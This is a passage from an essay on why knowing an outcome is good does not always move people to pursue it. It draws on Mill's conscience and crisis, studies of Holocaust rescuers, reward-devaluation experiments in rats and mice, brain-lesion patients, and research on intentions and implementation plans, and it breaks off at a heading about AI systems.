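Myles Burnyeat describes the stages of this education in *Aristotle on Learning to Be Good* (1980). The learner first finds out *that* particular acts are noble or just. Other people tell him so, but he has to make the judgement his own by learning to enjoy the acts. Burnyeat compares this to skiing, where learning to enjoy it isn't sharply distinct from learning that it is enjoyable. Shame helps at this stage because a learner who feels ashamed already wants to act well, unlike someone who worries only about punishment. Later he learns *why* the acts are noble, which is what Aristotle's lectures were for, and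 the explanation makes sense of things he already cares about.

If Ada had grown up this way, she would have shared her sweets and visited her sick grandmother long before anyone mentioned the greatest happiness principle. She would have learned it last, as an explanation of why those things were worth doing.

A child can practise sharing, but nobody can practise producing the greatest happiness, because there is no way to tell at the end of the afternoon whether she has succeeded. So practice is better at teaching a child to like certain kinds of act than to care about an outcome. A girl who drops a coin into a collecting tin every Saturday may come to love giving, and she may love it just as much if the man holding the tin keeps the money for himself. To care about the outcome, she would also have to learn to ask what happened to the money.

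### Mill on conscience

John Stuart Mill hoped that education could attach people's feelings to the general happiness itself. In the third chapter of *Utilitarianism*, he asks what would make anyone obey the principle of utility. He thought people could ask this about any standard they hadn't grown up with. An ordinary man feels he mustn't rob or murder, but when someone tells him that the general happiness is the reason, he wonders why he should promote that instead of his own happiness.

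Like Bentham, Mill thought that hope of favour and fear of punishment could support utility as well as they support any other standard. But he held that the ultimate sanction of every morality is a feeling in our own minds, the pain of violating our duty. In serious cases, a well-brought-up person feels this pain so strongly that the act seems impossible. Mill thought that the feeling usually comes mixed with sympathy, love, religious feeling, memories of childhood, the wish for other people's esteem and, above all, fear. To do wrong, we have to break through this "mass of feeling", which will probably return afterwards as remorse.

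Mill conceded that this sanction has no hold on people who lack the feelings, much the same point Hume had made about usefulness. He replied that such people won't obey any other moral principle either, unless they are afraid of the consequences. He didn't think it would help them to believe that duty is an objective fact. He argued that people are at least as sure that God exists, yet apart from hope of reward and fear of punishment, that belief affects what they do only in proportion to their religious feelings.

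Mill believed that we acquire our moral feelings, but that they are still natural, like speaking and farming, which we also have to learn. He thought that because we acquire these feelings, a determined educator could attach them to almost anything, however absurd or harmful. The power of education is therefore a reason to think that people could come to feel bound by the general happiness, but not that they should.

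It also creates a problem about how long the feelings will last. Suppose a boy's parents teach him to feel guilty whenever he eats with his left hand. Once he is old enough to ask what is wrong with it, the guilt will probably fade. Mill called this the "dissolving force of analysis", and he thought a utilitarian conscience would dissolve too if it were equally arbitrary. He argued that it isn't, because people naturally want to be in unity with one another, and society strengthens this wish:

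1. People can live together as equals only if they take everyone's interests into account.
2. As society becomes more equal, people have to live on these terms with more and more others.
3. When people work together for a shared end, they feel, at least for a while, that the others' interests are their own.
4. Everyone benefits when other people feel this way. Even someone who doesn't feel it himself has a reason to encourage it, so education and public opinion will reinforce it.

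This is a plausible account of how people come to care about those they live and work with, but it is less convincing about strangers. Ada has to consider her neighbours' interests if she wants to get on with them, but she doesn't need the cooperation of a child with malaria thousands of miles away. Bank robbers also work together for a shared goal, and they become loyal to one another without coming to care more about the bank's customers.

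Mill thought education could extend the feeling of unity with mankind much further than it had so far. He imagined a society that taught this unity as a religion and surrounded children with people who practised it. He thought the French philosopher Auguste Comte had shown that this was possible, but worried that it might work too well and threaten people's freedom and individuality. He admitted that in his own time the feeling was much weaker than selfishness in most people and that many didn't have it at all, so his case for the strength of the utilitarian conscience was largely a prediction.

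### How a means becomes an end

Mill explained in the next chapter how people can come to want something they didn't originally care about. At first, people want money only for what it will buy. But they associate it so closely with those things that many come to want it for itself. Some misers want to have money more than they want to spend it, and go on wanting more even as they lose interest in what it could buy.

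Mill thought the same could happen with virtue. A child may at first tell the truth because it pleases her parents and lying gets her into trouble. If she associates honesty with pleasure and lying with pain for long enough, she may come to love honesty for its own sake.

After that, habit can take over. Mill distinguished will from desire. He thought we start by willing what we desire, but can come to desire something only because we are used to willing it. To strengthen someone's weak will to be good, we first have to make them *want* to be good, by getting them to associate being good with pleasure or not being good with pain. Once their will is firm, they will act on it without thinking of pleasure or pain. Mill valued this habit because pleasant associations alone don't make us reliable enough for other people to count on.

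The miser's love of money outlasts his interest in what it was for, and someone who loves honesty may likewise tell the truth when a lie would do more good. Mill accepted this, saying that the state of mind most useful to the general happiness requires loving virtue even when it doesn't have its usual good results. Association can therefore turn an outcome standard into a motive, but the motive may be a character disposition, such as a love of honesty or kindness, rather than a desire for the outcome that justified teaching it.

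### Mill's crisis

Mill knew from experience that such an education could fail. His father, James Mill, had taught him at home, and at fifteen the younger Mill read Bentham and decided to become "a reformer of the world". This aim made him happy for about five years. Mill recalls in his *Autobiography* (1873) that one day in the autumn of 1826, when he was feeling dull, he asked himself whether it would be a great joy to him if all the reforms he was working for could happen at that instant. He realised at once that it would not, and felt that he had nothing left to live for.

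The mood lasted for months. His favourite books no longer moved him, and he became convinced that his love of mankind had worn out. He kept working from habit, and even wrote and gave speeches at his debating society, though he later remembered almost nothing about them.

Mill blamed his education for leaving him like a ship with "a rudder, but no sail". His father believed that we love and hate things because we associate them with pleasure or pain, so a teacher should get children to associate pleasure with whatever benefits mankind. Mill still accepted this theory, but he thought his teachers had relied too much on praise and blame, reward and punishment. These can create strong associations, but they don't create a natural tie between a child's pleasure and the good of mankind. His teachers had also trained him to analyse everything. Analysis strengthens our grasp of real causes and effects,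 so it doesn't harm prudence, but it weakens associations that are only a matter of feeling.

Mill still believed that other people's good was among the surest sources of happiness, and he says he never doubted that happiness was the test of conduct. But as in Hutcheson's remarks about rhubarb, knowing that a feeling would make him happy didn't give him the feeling.

Mill began to recover when he read a passage in the memoirs of the French writer Jean-François Marmontel, who lost his father as a boy and promised his grieving family that he would be everything to them. Mill imagined the scene vividly and cried, and was relieved that he could still feel something. Over the following months he began to enjoy books, conversation and public affairs again, although he had several relapses. Wordsworth's poems later helped too. He came to think that people need to cultivate their feelings as well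 as their intellect, and that they find happiness only by aiming at something else (the paradox of hedonism).

Mill's story shows that someone can believe an outcome is best, know exactly how he means to bring it about, and still be unmoved by the thought of it. It is much weaker evidence about why, because Mill lost interest in nearly everything. He says that he lost his vanity and ambition as completely as his benevolence, and for a time even music gave him no pleasure. If his teachers had simply attached his feelings to the general happiness in the wrong way, we might have expected him to go on enjoying other things. He could reply that on his theory all pleasures except bodily ones come from association, so analysis would dissolve all of those. But an ordinary illness would explain the facts equally well, and he suspected that many other people had had similar experiences.

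His question was also an odd test of whether he wanted the reforms. He asked whether their success would make him happy, but a person can want something without expecting to enjoy it. For example, a dying man may want his children to be well off after his death.

Elsewhere in the *Autobiography*, Mill says that zeal for the good of mankind was his strongest sentiment in his youth, but that it was little more than "zeal for speculative opinions" and wasn't rooted in benevolence or sympathy. On this account, he had little love of mankind for analysis to destroy. He had loved a theory and a cause, and perhaps being good at arguing for them. This is compatible with his other account if his benevolence was always weak, but the two suggest different advice to a parent. If analysis destroyed his feelings, a parent might protect a child's feelings by putting off logic for a few years. If he never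 had them, the parent should worry more about what the praise is for, because James Mill praised and blamed a boy who was learning to reason about human happiness, and may have taught him to love the reasoning.

Mill drafted his account of the crisis in the 1850s, more than twenty-five years after it happened and long after he had decided that Bentham neglected feeling. The introduction to *Mill on Ethics & Religion*, a volume of his collected works, notes that his description of his younger self closely resembles his description of Bentham. Another volume, *Mill’s Autobiography, Literary Essays*, calls the chapter on his early campaigning "an excellent foil" for the chapter on the crisis. Mill may have remembered selectively without inventing anything. And since nobody can know how he would have turned out with a different father, we can't tell from his case alone whether his education caused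 the collapse.

### People who hid Jews

In August 1942, German and Ukrainian soldiers shot the family of a twelve-year-old Polish Jew, Samuel Oliner, along with about a thousand other people. Samuel escaped to the house of Balwina Piecuch, a Catholic who had gone to school with his father. She fed him, gave him a Polish name, taught him the catechism so he could pass as a Catholic, and helped him find work on a farm. Oliner became a sociologist in the United States and spent his career studying people like her.

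*The Altruistic Personality* (Oliner and Oliner, 1988) compares people who had rescued Jews with people who had not, using interviews with 406 rescuers, 126 non-rescuers and 150 survivors. Zuzanna Smolenska and Janusz Reykowski, two psychologists on the research team, report in *Embracing the Other*, edited by Oliner, Oliner and colleagues (1992), that the team found rescuers mainly through Yad Vashem, the Israeli institute that honours them. The comparison group included people who had lived in the same neighbourhoods and done nothing, and people who had joined the resistance but hadn't helped Jews. Everyone answered the same questions, in interviews that lasted several hours.

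Nearly all of them had known at the time that the Nazis were persecuting Jews. Some non-rescuers remembered this only as a fact. Others had wept or had despised the persecutors, but hadn't done anything. Smolenska and Reykowski think that the rescuers, unlike the non-rescuers, saw the situation as a demand on them. They pictured something that didn't exist yet but could, such as a Jew with a hiding place, false papers, or enough knowledge of a Catholic prayer to get past a guard. The non-rescuers who wept had feelings about the outcome but no goal. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that Ada lacks only pity.

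The Oliners sorted the rescuers by what had led them to help for the first time.

| Main motive | Share of rescuers | What set it off | A reason one rescuer gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 37% | Meeting someone in need | "I knew they needed help" |
| Group norms | 52% | Seeing that a norm of their church, family or other group applied to them | "Because I was a Christian. It was our duty" |
| Principle | 11% | Seeing a violation of a principle such as justice | "each man is equal" |

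These percentages are less exact than they look. Smolenska and Reykowski say that pure cases are rare and that motives changed. Someone might take in a family because his priest asked him to, grow fond of them, and keep sheltering them for their own sake. People also explain themselves in stock phrases, so two rescuers who both said they acted for "God and country" might have meant quite different things.

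Still, group norms were the most common motive. Some of these rescuers depended on their group's continuing approval. Others had absorbed the norm so thoroughly that they saw helping as part of who they were. Upbringing had given them a motive in roughly the way Mill hoped it could, but the same process would have given them a worse motive if their group had taught them to hate Jews.

In the reasons that Smolenska and Reykowski quote, no rescuer mentions the greatest total good. The empathic rescuers usually wanted a very particular outcome, such as for this mother and her child to live. Those who acted on principle often knew that they couldn't stop the killing, and wanted at least to keep the principle alive by acting on it. Hardly any of these people seem to have needed consequentialism to do what they did, though a consequentialist would approve of almost all of it.

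### What the rescuers' parents did

In *Ordinary Heroes*, Samuel Oliner (2001) later summed up 1,500 interviews covering hospice volunteers, philanthropists and military heroes as well as rescuers. He reported that altruists had learned an ethic of caring and social responsibility from their parents and other important people. Their parents were also likely to have disciplined them by reasoning with them and teaching them to consider the consequences of their misbehavior.

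This kind of discipline directs a child's attention to outcomes. When a boy pushes a girl off a swing, his father might point out that she is crying and ask what might cheer her up. A smack would teach the boy that pushing leads to smacks, but this teaches him to notice what his actions do to other people. He is practising something closer to concern for an outcome than the girl with the collecting tin was.

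But the interviews can't establish that reasoning with children makes them altruistic. The rescuers were describing their childhoods about forty years after the war, and those who had received medals for kindness may have remembered their parents as kinder than they were. Kind parents may also have passed on a kind temperament through their genes, or found it easy to reason with a child who was already considerate. The team could find only rescuers whose deeds a survivor had reported. Helping may also have changed the rescuers. Midlarsky (2005) measured their personalities decades after the war, so a trait that distinguished them from bystanders could have resulted from the rescue as well as caused it.

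Even if upbringing did make a difference, it did not turn most people into rescuers. Midlarsky cites an estimate that about half of one percent of the population under occupation took part in rescue, which is 5,000 people in a million. Suppose that 60% of those rescuers and 30% of everyone else had parents who reasoned with them (these percentages are invented). Then about 301,500 people in the million had such parents, and 3,000 of them, or about 1%, were rescuers.

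| Parents' discipline | Rescuers | Others | Share who rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 3,000 | 298,500 | 1.0% |
| Other | 2,000 | 696,500 | 0.3% |

People whose parents reasoned with them would then have been about three and a half times as likely to rescue someone, yet 99% of them would have rescued nobody. Circumstances must be part of the reason. Many people never had the chance to rescue anyone, and Fogelman notes in *The Rescuer Self* that the Nazis carried out some roundups so quickly that bystanders had no time to think. Some rescuers had a goal once a victim came to their door, and only had to work out how to achieve it. Smolenska and Reykowski add that rescuers tended to believe they could cope with difficult problems, which is also a disposition, though not a moral one.

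The Oliners' own explanation was "extensivity", a tendency to take on commitments and responsibilities towards many different kinds of people. Einolf (2010) says researchers wanted something like this because the pleasure of helping may be enough to explain small favours, but hardly seems enough to explain risking one's life.

Research on more ordinary helping also suggests that sympathy isn't the only thing that leads people to help. In *Helping but Not Always Empathic*, Bekkers and Wilhelm used a national survey of Americans to compare how well helping was predicted by a tendency to feel concern for people in trouble and by the belief that one ought to care about others. On the whole, the belief was the better predictor. This seems to favor Price over Hume, but a survey can't show whether the belief moved anyone, because people who already enjoy helping may be quicker to agree that everyone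 should.

To test whether upbringing *causes* people to help, researchers would have to change it for some children and not others. Fabian Kosse and colleagues came close to this in *The Formation of Prosociality* (2020). They randomly offered some German primary-school children a mentor, usually a university student, who spent time with the child for about a year. They then measured prosociality, meaning roughly how much a child shared with, trusted and considered other people. Children offered a mentor became more prosocial than the others, and the difference remained two years after the programme ended. Because the offer was random, kinder parents or easier children can't explain the result.

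The experiment shows that a year with a mentor can change how a child treats other people for some time afterwards. The mentors cooked, played and went on outings with the children rather than teaching them a moral theory, so it's unclear whether reasoning, example or just the extra attention made the difference. It is harder to measure whether these eight-year-olds will care about strangers they never meet, as Ada would have to.

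## What happens when people or animals know a goal's value but are not moved?

Mill's memoir isn't enough to determine why the reforms he still believed in stopped motivating him. Experimenters can better separate the possible causes by changing what an outcome is worth to an animal and seeing whether the animal behaves differently, or by finding patients who still react to a better outcome and measuring how hard they work for it.

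### Rats and spoiled pellets

Many early psychologists thought that a rat presses a lever out of something like a reflex. On this view, food strengthens the link between seeing the lever and pressing it, and the rat needn't have any idea what pressing will bring. Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), tested this in three steps:

1. Hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of pellet. They also got a second kind for free, whatever they did.
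2. The experimenters took the lever away. They then made some rats ill after eating the pellets they had earned, and others ill after eating the free ones.
3. The rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivered anything.

Rats that had come to dislike the earned pellets pressed less than rats that had come to dislike the free ones. Pressing produced nothing during the test, so the rats couldn't have learned then that it led to something nasty. They must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings these pellets and that these pellets are bad.

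In a 1982 follow-up, Adams let some rats earn 500 pellets instead of 100 before he spoiled the pellets. The rats with more practice kept pressing at much the same rate. Psychologists now call an action goal-directed if it changes with the value of its outcome, and a habit if it doesn't. According to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, an animal has the goal in memory when it performs a goal-directed action, but performs a habit more automatically, without the goal in memory.

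A rat may know that food has gone bad and still work for it out of habit. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes rats that kept pressing a lever for pellets that had made them ill. In the same test, they went to the food tray less often than rats whose pellets were still good, so their dislike of the pellets affected their visits to the tray but not their pressing. Some of these rats had also received a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor. When the lever began to deliver the pellets again, those rats kept pressing as often as rats that still liked them.

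Unlike Ada, who values an outcome but doesn't act, the rats with habits keep acting after they stop valuing the outcome. Their behavior supports Pineda-Oliva's view that an agent can tend to do something without wanting what it leads to.

*Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports that spoiling the food reduced lever pressing in rats trained for 16 sessions but not in rats trained for 31, as the usual account predicts. But it also made no difference in rats trained for only 2 or 8 sessions, which can hardly have formed a habit through long practice. So when an animal ignores a change in value, it may have stopped thinking about the outcome, or it may not yet have properly connected the outcome with the lever.

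Psychologists have also had trouble reproducing the effect of practice in people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported it in 2009. Volunteers pressed buttons for chocolates or corn chips and then ate one of the two until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack afterwards, but those who had trained for three days didn't. Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) tried in five experiments to create habits by training people for longer, and failed every time. In 2022, Eva Pool and colleagues published a joint study by four laboratories, which had registered their plans in advance. They found no overall effect of the amount of training either.

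Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) did bring out habits by making people respond too quickly to think. People may therefore have habits that they usually override when they have time to think. If so, we can't infer from studies of rats that Ada would stop caring where her money goes after giving it every spring for ten years.

### Drinking when thirsty

A thirsty rat that has learned how to get a drink doesn't always try to get one. In an experiment described in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain. One action earned food pellets and the other sugar solution. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry. The rats worked harder for the solution only if they had been allowed to drink it while thirsty.

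Bernard Balleine found the same with hunger in 1992. According to *Animal emotion*, he trained rats that weren't short of food to press a lever for a food they had never eaten. He then deprived some of them of food and tested them all with a lever that delivered nothing. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others, but hunger did affect how much rats pressed if they had already eaten the new food while hungry.

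Dickinson and Balleine called this incentive learning. They concluded that a change in an animal's needs doesn't directly change what it works for. The animal first has to find out, by eating or drinking, what the outcome is like when it has that need. The same is true when a need goes away. Rats that learned to press a lever while hungry don't slow down when they are full until they have tried the food while full.

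Hutcheson might have welcomed these results, since the thirsty rat has a need and knows which action brings the liquid but still lacks something. It is harder to say whether it lacks a desire or a piece of information. *On the origin of the reward function* describes what the rats acquire as knowledge of the states in which an outcome is more or less desirable. On that reading, a rat that has never drunk sugar solution when thirsty doesn't yet know that the solution is worth having, so it isn't an example of knowing a goal's value and being unmoved. Alternatively, the rat may have to enjoy the liquid before it can want it. Both readings predict the same behaviour, and rats can't tell us which is right.

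A person could also learn that the drink will quench her thirst by being told. Ada has never had malaria or nursed a child who had it, but she can read about it. The experiments suggest that experience may make an outcome motivate us when it didn't before, much as the film about the textile workers seems to have done for Roberta. But the experiments don't show that only experience can do this for people.

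Even rats can be drawn to a cue for something they have never enjoyed. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes a theory that the pull of a cue, such as the smell of food, depends on the animal's present bodily state as well as on what it has learned. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge tested a prediction of this theory in 2013. They taught rats that when a certain lever appeared, a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea would follow. The rats came to shrink from the lever. The experimenters then gave them drugs that made their bodies crave salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed up to it and nibbled it, though the salt water had always tasted disgusting to them.

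Balleine's rats worked harder for food only after they had tasted it, whereas Robinson and Berridge's rats ran to the signal for salt without tasting the salt again. So being drawn to a cue and working for an outcome seem to depend on different processes, and a failure of either could leave a person or animal "not moved".

### Mice without dopamine

Richard Palmiter's group at the University of Washington bred mice that lack dopamine, a chemical brain cells use to signal to one another, in the cells that normally make it. Qun-Yong Zhou and Palmiter reported in 1995 that these mice seem normal at birth but stop feeding and become almost motionless within a few weeks. Without treatment they starve, even with food in easy reach. A daily injection of L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, gets them moving and eating for several hours.

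Claire Cannon and Palmiter found in 2003 that mice without dopamine still preferred sweetened water to plain water when they drank, which is evidence against the explanation that they no longer find food good. In 2005, Siobhan Robinson and colleagues, including Palmiter, tested whether the mice can't learn where food is, using a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. They gave some of the mice caffeine, which made them active enough to explore without restoring their dopamine. These mice didn't reliably go to the food. But when the experimenters later gave them L-DOPA, they chose the correct arm as though they had already learned it. Robinson's team concluded that mice without dopamine can like rewards and learn about them, but can't seek them.

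These mice fit this section's question better than the thirsty rats do, because they had apparently learned where the food was and could enjoy it. But they had a severe lifelong abnormality, and being given caffeine is not the same as being normally active, so the separation between knowing a goal's value and being moved by it may be less clean in a healthy animal.

If an animal can't pursue food without dopamine, its pursuit depends on dopamine. It doesn't follow that desire is whatever dopamine does, just as the fact that nobody can see without an optic nerve doesn't tell us what seeing is. People who agree about everything a mouse without dopamine does can still disagree about whether it wants food. On Schroeder's theory, which ties desire to a kind of learning that dopamine drives, the mouse presumably has no desire for food. Someone who identifies desire with a tendency to be pleased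 could say that the mouse wants food but doesn't go to get it.

### Squeezing for money

Some people with damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, behave rather like Palmiter's mice. Laplane and Dubois (2001) call this syndrome auto-activation deficit. The patients rarely start doing, thinking or feeling anything by themselves, and they typically say that their minds are empty when nobody is stimulating them. But when someone prompts them, their behaviour, thinking and emotions become normal.

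In "Drowning Mr. M" (2005), Patrick Verstichel and Pascale Larrouy described a man with a similar loss of motivation who stopped swimming in the middle of a pool and began to sink. He could swim and knew what was happening, but he did nothing to save himself, and someone had to pull him out.

Doctors disagree about how to classify such cases. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* cites a survey in which fewer than half of the British neurologists and psychiatrists interviewed thought disorders of drive and motivation were distinct from depression.

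In 2008, Liane Schmidt and colleagues used a hand grip to find out what these patients lack. They report in *Disconnecting force from money* that they tested 13 people with auto-activation deficit, all with damage on both sides of the basal ganglia. They compared them with 13 people who had Parkinson's disease and were not taking medication for it. Parkinson's disease reduces dopamine in the same part of the brain and often makes people apathetic, so the comparison group had motivational problems of its own. Everyone did two tasks:

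- In the instructed task, the experimenters told people how hard to squeeze.
- In the incentive task, people could win different amounts of money, and how much they won depended on how hard they squeezed.

The experimenters also measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly because something has aroused them.

| | Auto-activation deficit | Parkinson's disease |
|---|---|---|
| Squeezed harder when told to | Yes | Yes |
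| Skin response to the money at stake | Same as the other group | Same as the other group |
| Squeezed harder for more money | No | Yes |

The instructed task rules out weak hands as the explanation. The skin responses suggest that the patients weren't indifferent to the money, or at least that their bodies reacted to it as the other group's did. Schmidt's team concluded that the damage had disconnected the patients' movements from their emotional evaluation of the reward.

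An earlier experiment had found almost the opposite in healthy people. *How the Brain Translates Money into Force* (Pessiglione, Schmidt and colleagues, 2007) reports that volunteers squeezed a grip harder for larger sums of money, even when the sums appeared too briefly for them to report how much was at stake. They were moved by a value they didn't consciously know, whereas Schmidt's patients reacted to the value without being moved by it.

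Whether Schmidt's patients *wanted* the larger sums depends on what wanting is. If it is a disposition to act, they didn't want the larger sums more than the smaller ones. If it is a disposition to be pleased or displeased, perhaps they did, and they would be a real-life case similar to Strawson's Weather Watchers. But skin conductance measures arousal, not pleasure, and a person can find a large number on a screen arousing without hoping to get the money. So the experiment can't settle which theory is right, but it does show that a person can react to an outcome without working for it.

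It also shows that the patients could still squeeze as hard as someone asked them to, and they presumably understood that squeezing harder would earn more. But they lacked whatever normally turns the prospect of a reward into effort. Like Carroll's regress, this suggests that an agent needs a disposition to pursue its ends, but not that it needs benevolence, because money also failed to motivate these patients.

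### Roskies and patient EVR

Adina Roskies argued in "Are Ethical Judgments Intrinsically Motivational?" (2003) that some patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain, know what they ought to do but feel none of the inclination that Price thought must come with that knowledge.

The best-known of these patients is EVR, an accountant who was 35 when surgeons removed a tumour from this region. His intelligence remained well above average, but he lost his savings in a business with a disreputable partner, lost a series of jobs, and divorced twice. He could spend hours choosing a restaurant, comparing menus and seating plans and driving to each place to see how busy it was, and still be unable to decide. Yet when Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio gave him a standard test of moral reasoning, in a study published in 1991, he did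 at least as well as most adults.

Damasio's team had also shown disturbing pictures to several patients with this kind of damage, who lacked the skin responses that other people had. One patient said that he knew the pictures ought to disturb him but that they didn't.

Roskies's argument is roughly this:

1. These patients sincerely judge that they ought to do certain things.
2. They have no motivation to do those things.
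3. So a moral judgement doesn't guarantee any motivation.

One objection to the first step is that the patients are only repeating what other people call right. Roskies answers that they led ordinary moral lives before the damage, use moral words as they always did, and can reason about new cases. This is a good answer for someone like EVR, who had been a respected member of his church and had presumably meant what he said there. Michael Cholbi replied in 2006 that we normally decide what people believe partly by what they do, so what the patients say isn't enough to show that they have the relevant beliefs. But a critic who denies that they have these beliefs needs some reason besides their failure to act, because otherwise no possible patient could count against Price.

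Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine raised a more damaging objection in 2008. The tests covered EVR's judgements about what people in stories should do, but not about what he himself ought to do now, which is the judgement that Price thought must move us. When Saver and Damasio had him list possible ways of handling a social situation, he produced plenty, then said he still wouldn't know what to do. This, like his trouble with restaurants, suggests that he often reached no judgement, so he may not have been failing to act on one.

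Kennett and Fine also doubted that such patients lack moral motives. Adults who suffer this damage mostly mismanage their own affairs, and few become cruel or criminal. Patients who suffer it in infancy can behave much worse. But Steven Anderson and colleagues described two such patients in 1999 and found that their moral reasoning was childish too, so these patients don't clearly have the judgements that Roskies's first step requires.

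The skin responses are weak evidence for her second step. Schmidt's patients had skin responses to money but didn't work for it, so the responses don't measure how motivated someone is. And Damasio's patients responded more normally when the experimenters asked them to describe the pictures, which suggests that their feelings were hard to trigger rather than absent.

Later research made it less clear that the patients' moral judgements are normal. Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) gave moral dilemmas to six people with ventromedial damage. The patients answered most of the dilemmas much as other people did, but they were more willing to approve of doing something horrible to save more lives, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers won't find a group of people in hiding. Roskies could say that an unusual moral judgement is still a moral judgement. Still, it is odd that people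 with blunted emotions were more inclined than others to say that the best outcome justified the act.

Researchers have also tested these patients with a card game that doesn't involve morality. Players choose from four decks, two that pay large sums but lose more in the long run and two that pay small sums but come out ahead. Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported in 1997 that three of their six patients could eventually explain which decks were bad but kept choosing them. This looks like a clear case of people who know what is best for them and aren't moved by it.

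Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found a less dramatic explanation in 2005. In the original game, the bad decks begin with a run of wins, so everyone starts out liking them and has to change their mind. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage played about as well as healthy people. The patients seem to have trouble giving up a preference, rather than a general problem with being moved by what they know.

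So Roskies's patients are not convincing counterexamples to Price. Even if they were, they would not show whether Ada's judgement moved her on the day she read the charity's accounts.

### From intending to doing

People with healthy brains often fail to do what they mean to do. Feil and colleagues (2023) found that only 52.4% of people who intended to reach a certain level of physical activity reached it. This figure doesn't show that intentions have no effect. It also doesn't show that intentions caused the exercise among those who succeeded, because people who already exercise a lot find it easy to intend to exercise.

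To test how intentions affect behaviour, Webb and Sheeran, in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), combined 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a comparison group, then measured their behaviour. The treatments raised intentions by 0.66 and changed behaviour by 0.36, measured in *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by how much people typically vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person exceeded about 75% of the comparison group in strength of intention, but only about 64% in behaviour.

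Conner and Norman's *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (2025) reviews this research and two later meta-analyses of the same kind. Rhodes and Dickau (2012) looked only at physical activity, while McDermott and colleagues (2016) also included healthy eating.

| Meta-analysis | Experiments | Change in intention | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
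| Rhodes and Dickau | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott and colleagues | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

Even these figures may overstate the effect of intentions, because a treatment can change behaviour in other ways, for instance by making people more confident. Webb and Sheeran found 15 further experiments in which the treatment hardly changed intentions (0.07) but behaviour still changed by 0.20. If we use those as a baseline, an extra change of 0.59 in intentions (0.66 − 0.07) went with an extra change of 0.16 in behaviour (0.36 − 0.20), or a little over a quarter as much. The comparison is rough, since the two sets of experiments may have differed in other respects.

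Strengthening an intention had less effect on things people often do in the same surroundings, where habits are likely to form, and more effect when people had more control over what they were doing. Conner and Norman also report that intentions predict behaviour less well among poor people, probably because the same goal takes more time and effort when you have fewer resources. So not all of the gap between intending and doing is a failure of motivation. If Ada's bank had frozen her account, she couldn't give her £1,000 however much she wanted to.

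Intentions also predict behaviour better when they last. In one study, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people whose intentions were stable, and at 0.27 among people whose intentions kept changing. This is some evidence that a standing state of mind affects behaviour more than a passing one. But the study compared people and did not try to make anyone's intentions more stable, and people may keep an intention because they are already managing to carry it out.

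Someone who intends to act has already decided to do so, whereas Ada had only accepted that giving would be best. Psychologists have studied something closer to her judgement, which they call instrumental attitudes. These are opinions about whether doing something is, say, healthy or valuable, as distinct from experiential attitudes, which are about whether it is pleasant or interesting.

Conner and Norman report that experiential attitudes correlate with behaviour at 0.30 and instrumental ones at 0.19. When researchers consider both together and control for past behaviour, only experiential attitudes still predict a change. Thinking that an act is worthwhile seems to make less difference than expecting to enjoy it. This favours Hume over Price only slightly, because most of the research is about behaviour such as exercise and diet, which mainly benefits the person herself, and most people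 who think healthy food is good for them don't think they have a moral duty to eat it.

### Plans that begin with "if"

The psychologists Gollwitzer and Oettingen point out that an ordinary goal "merely" specifies an end state that someone wants, as an outcome-defined objective does. They contrast it with an implementation intention, which is a plan for when, where and how to act. For example, "I want fewer children to die of malaria" is a goal, while "If my salary arrives, then I will open the charity's website and give £1,000" is an implementation intention. Because the plan ties an action to a cue, Ada can start when she notices the cue, without deliberating again.

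A 2006 meta-analysis of 94 tests found that such plans helped people reach their goals, with a *d* of 0.65. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) combined 642 tests. According to The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*, the average effect was 0.36 overall and 0.27 for behaviour alone. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, and one method of correcting for this reduced the overall average to 0.15. The plans probably help, but much less than the 2006 figure suggested.

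The benefit also varies a lot between tasks. In a study of 114 women at an English medical practice, Paschal Sheeran and Sheina Orbell asked some of them to write down when, where and how they would make an appointment for cervical screening. Within three months, 92% of this group had attended, compared with 69% of the women who hadn't written a plan. Both groups were already keen to go.

David Nickerson and Todd Rogers tested whether making a plan helps people vote, using 287,228 registered Democrats before the 2008 Pennsylvania primary. Callers asked people whether they meant to vote, and then what time they would go, where they would come from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout was 43.8% among people assigned to these calls and 42.9% among people who got no call, a difference of about nine voters per thousand. Many of those assigned never picked up the phone, so the effect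 on people who did was larger. Part of that effect may have come from the reminder rather than the plan, since the other group got neither.

These experiments suggest that a person who wants an outcome but lacks the disposition to pursue it can supply part of that disposition herself. In a few minutes, she can plan to take one specific action when she meets one specific cue, without the years of practice it may take to become kind or reliable. Such a plan is a disposition because it stays with her while she is thinking about other things, but it is much narrower than kindness and won't make her notice a neighbour with a broken leg.

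Sheeran and colleagues found that plans worked better when people rehearsed them and when people were highly motivated to reach the goal. If Ada wants fewer children to die but keeps forgetting the transfer, a plan may be all she needs. If she only agrees that fewer deaths would be better, she could write down the same plan, recognise her salary's arrival as the cue, and still spend the money on a bicycle.

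## Do AI systems come to want the outcome they were trained on?

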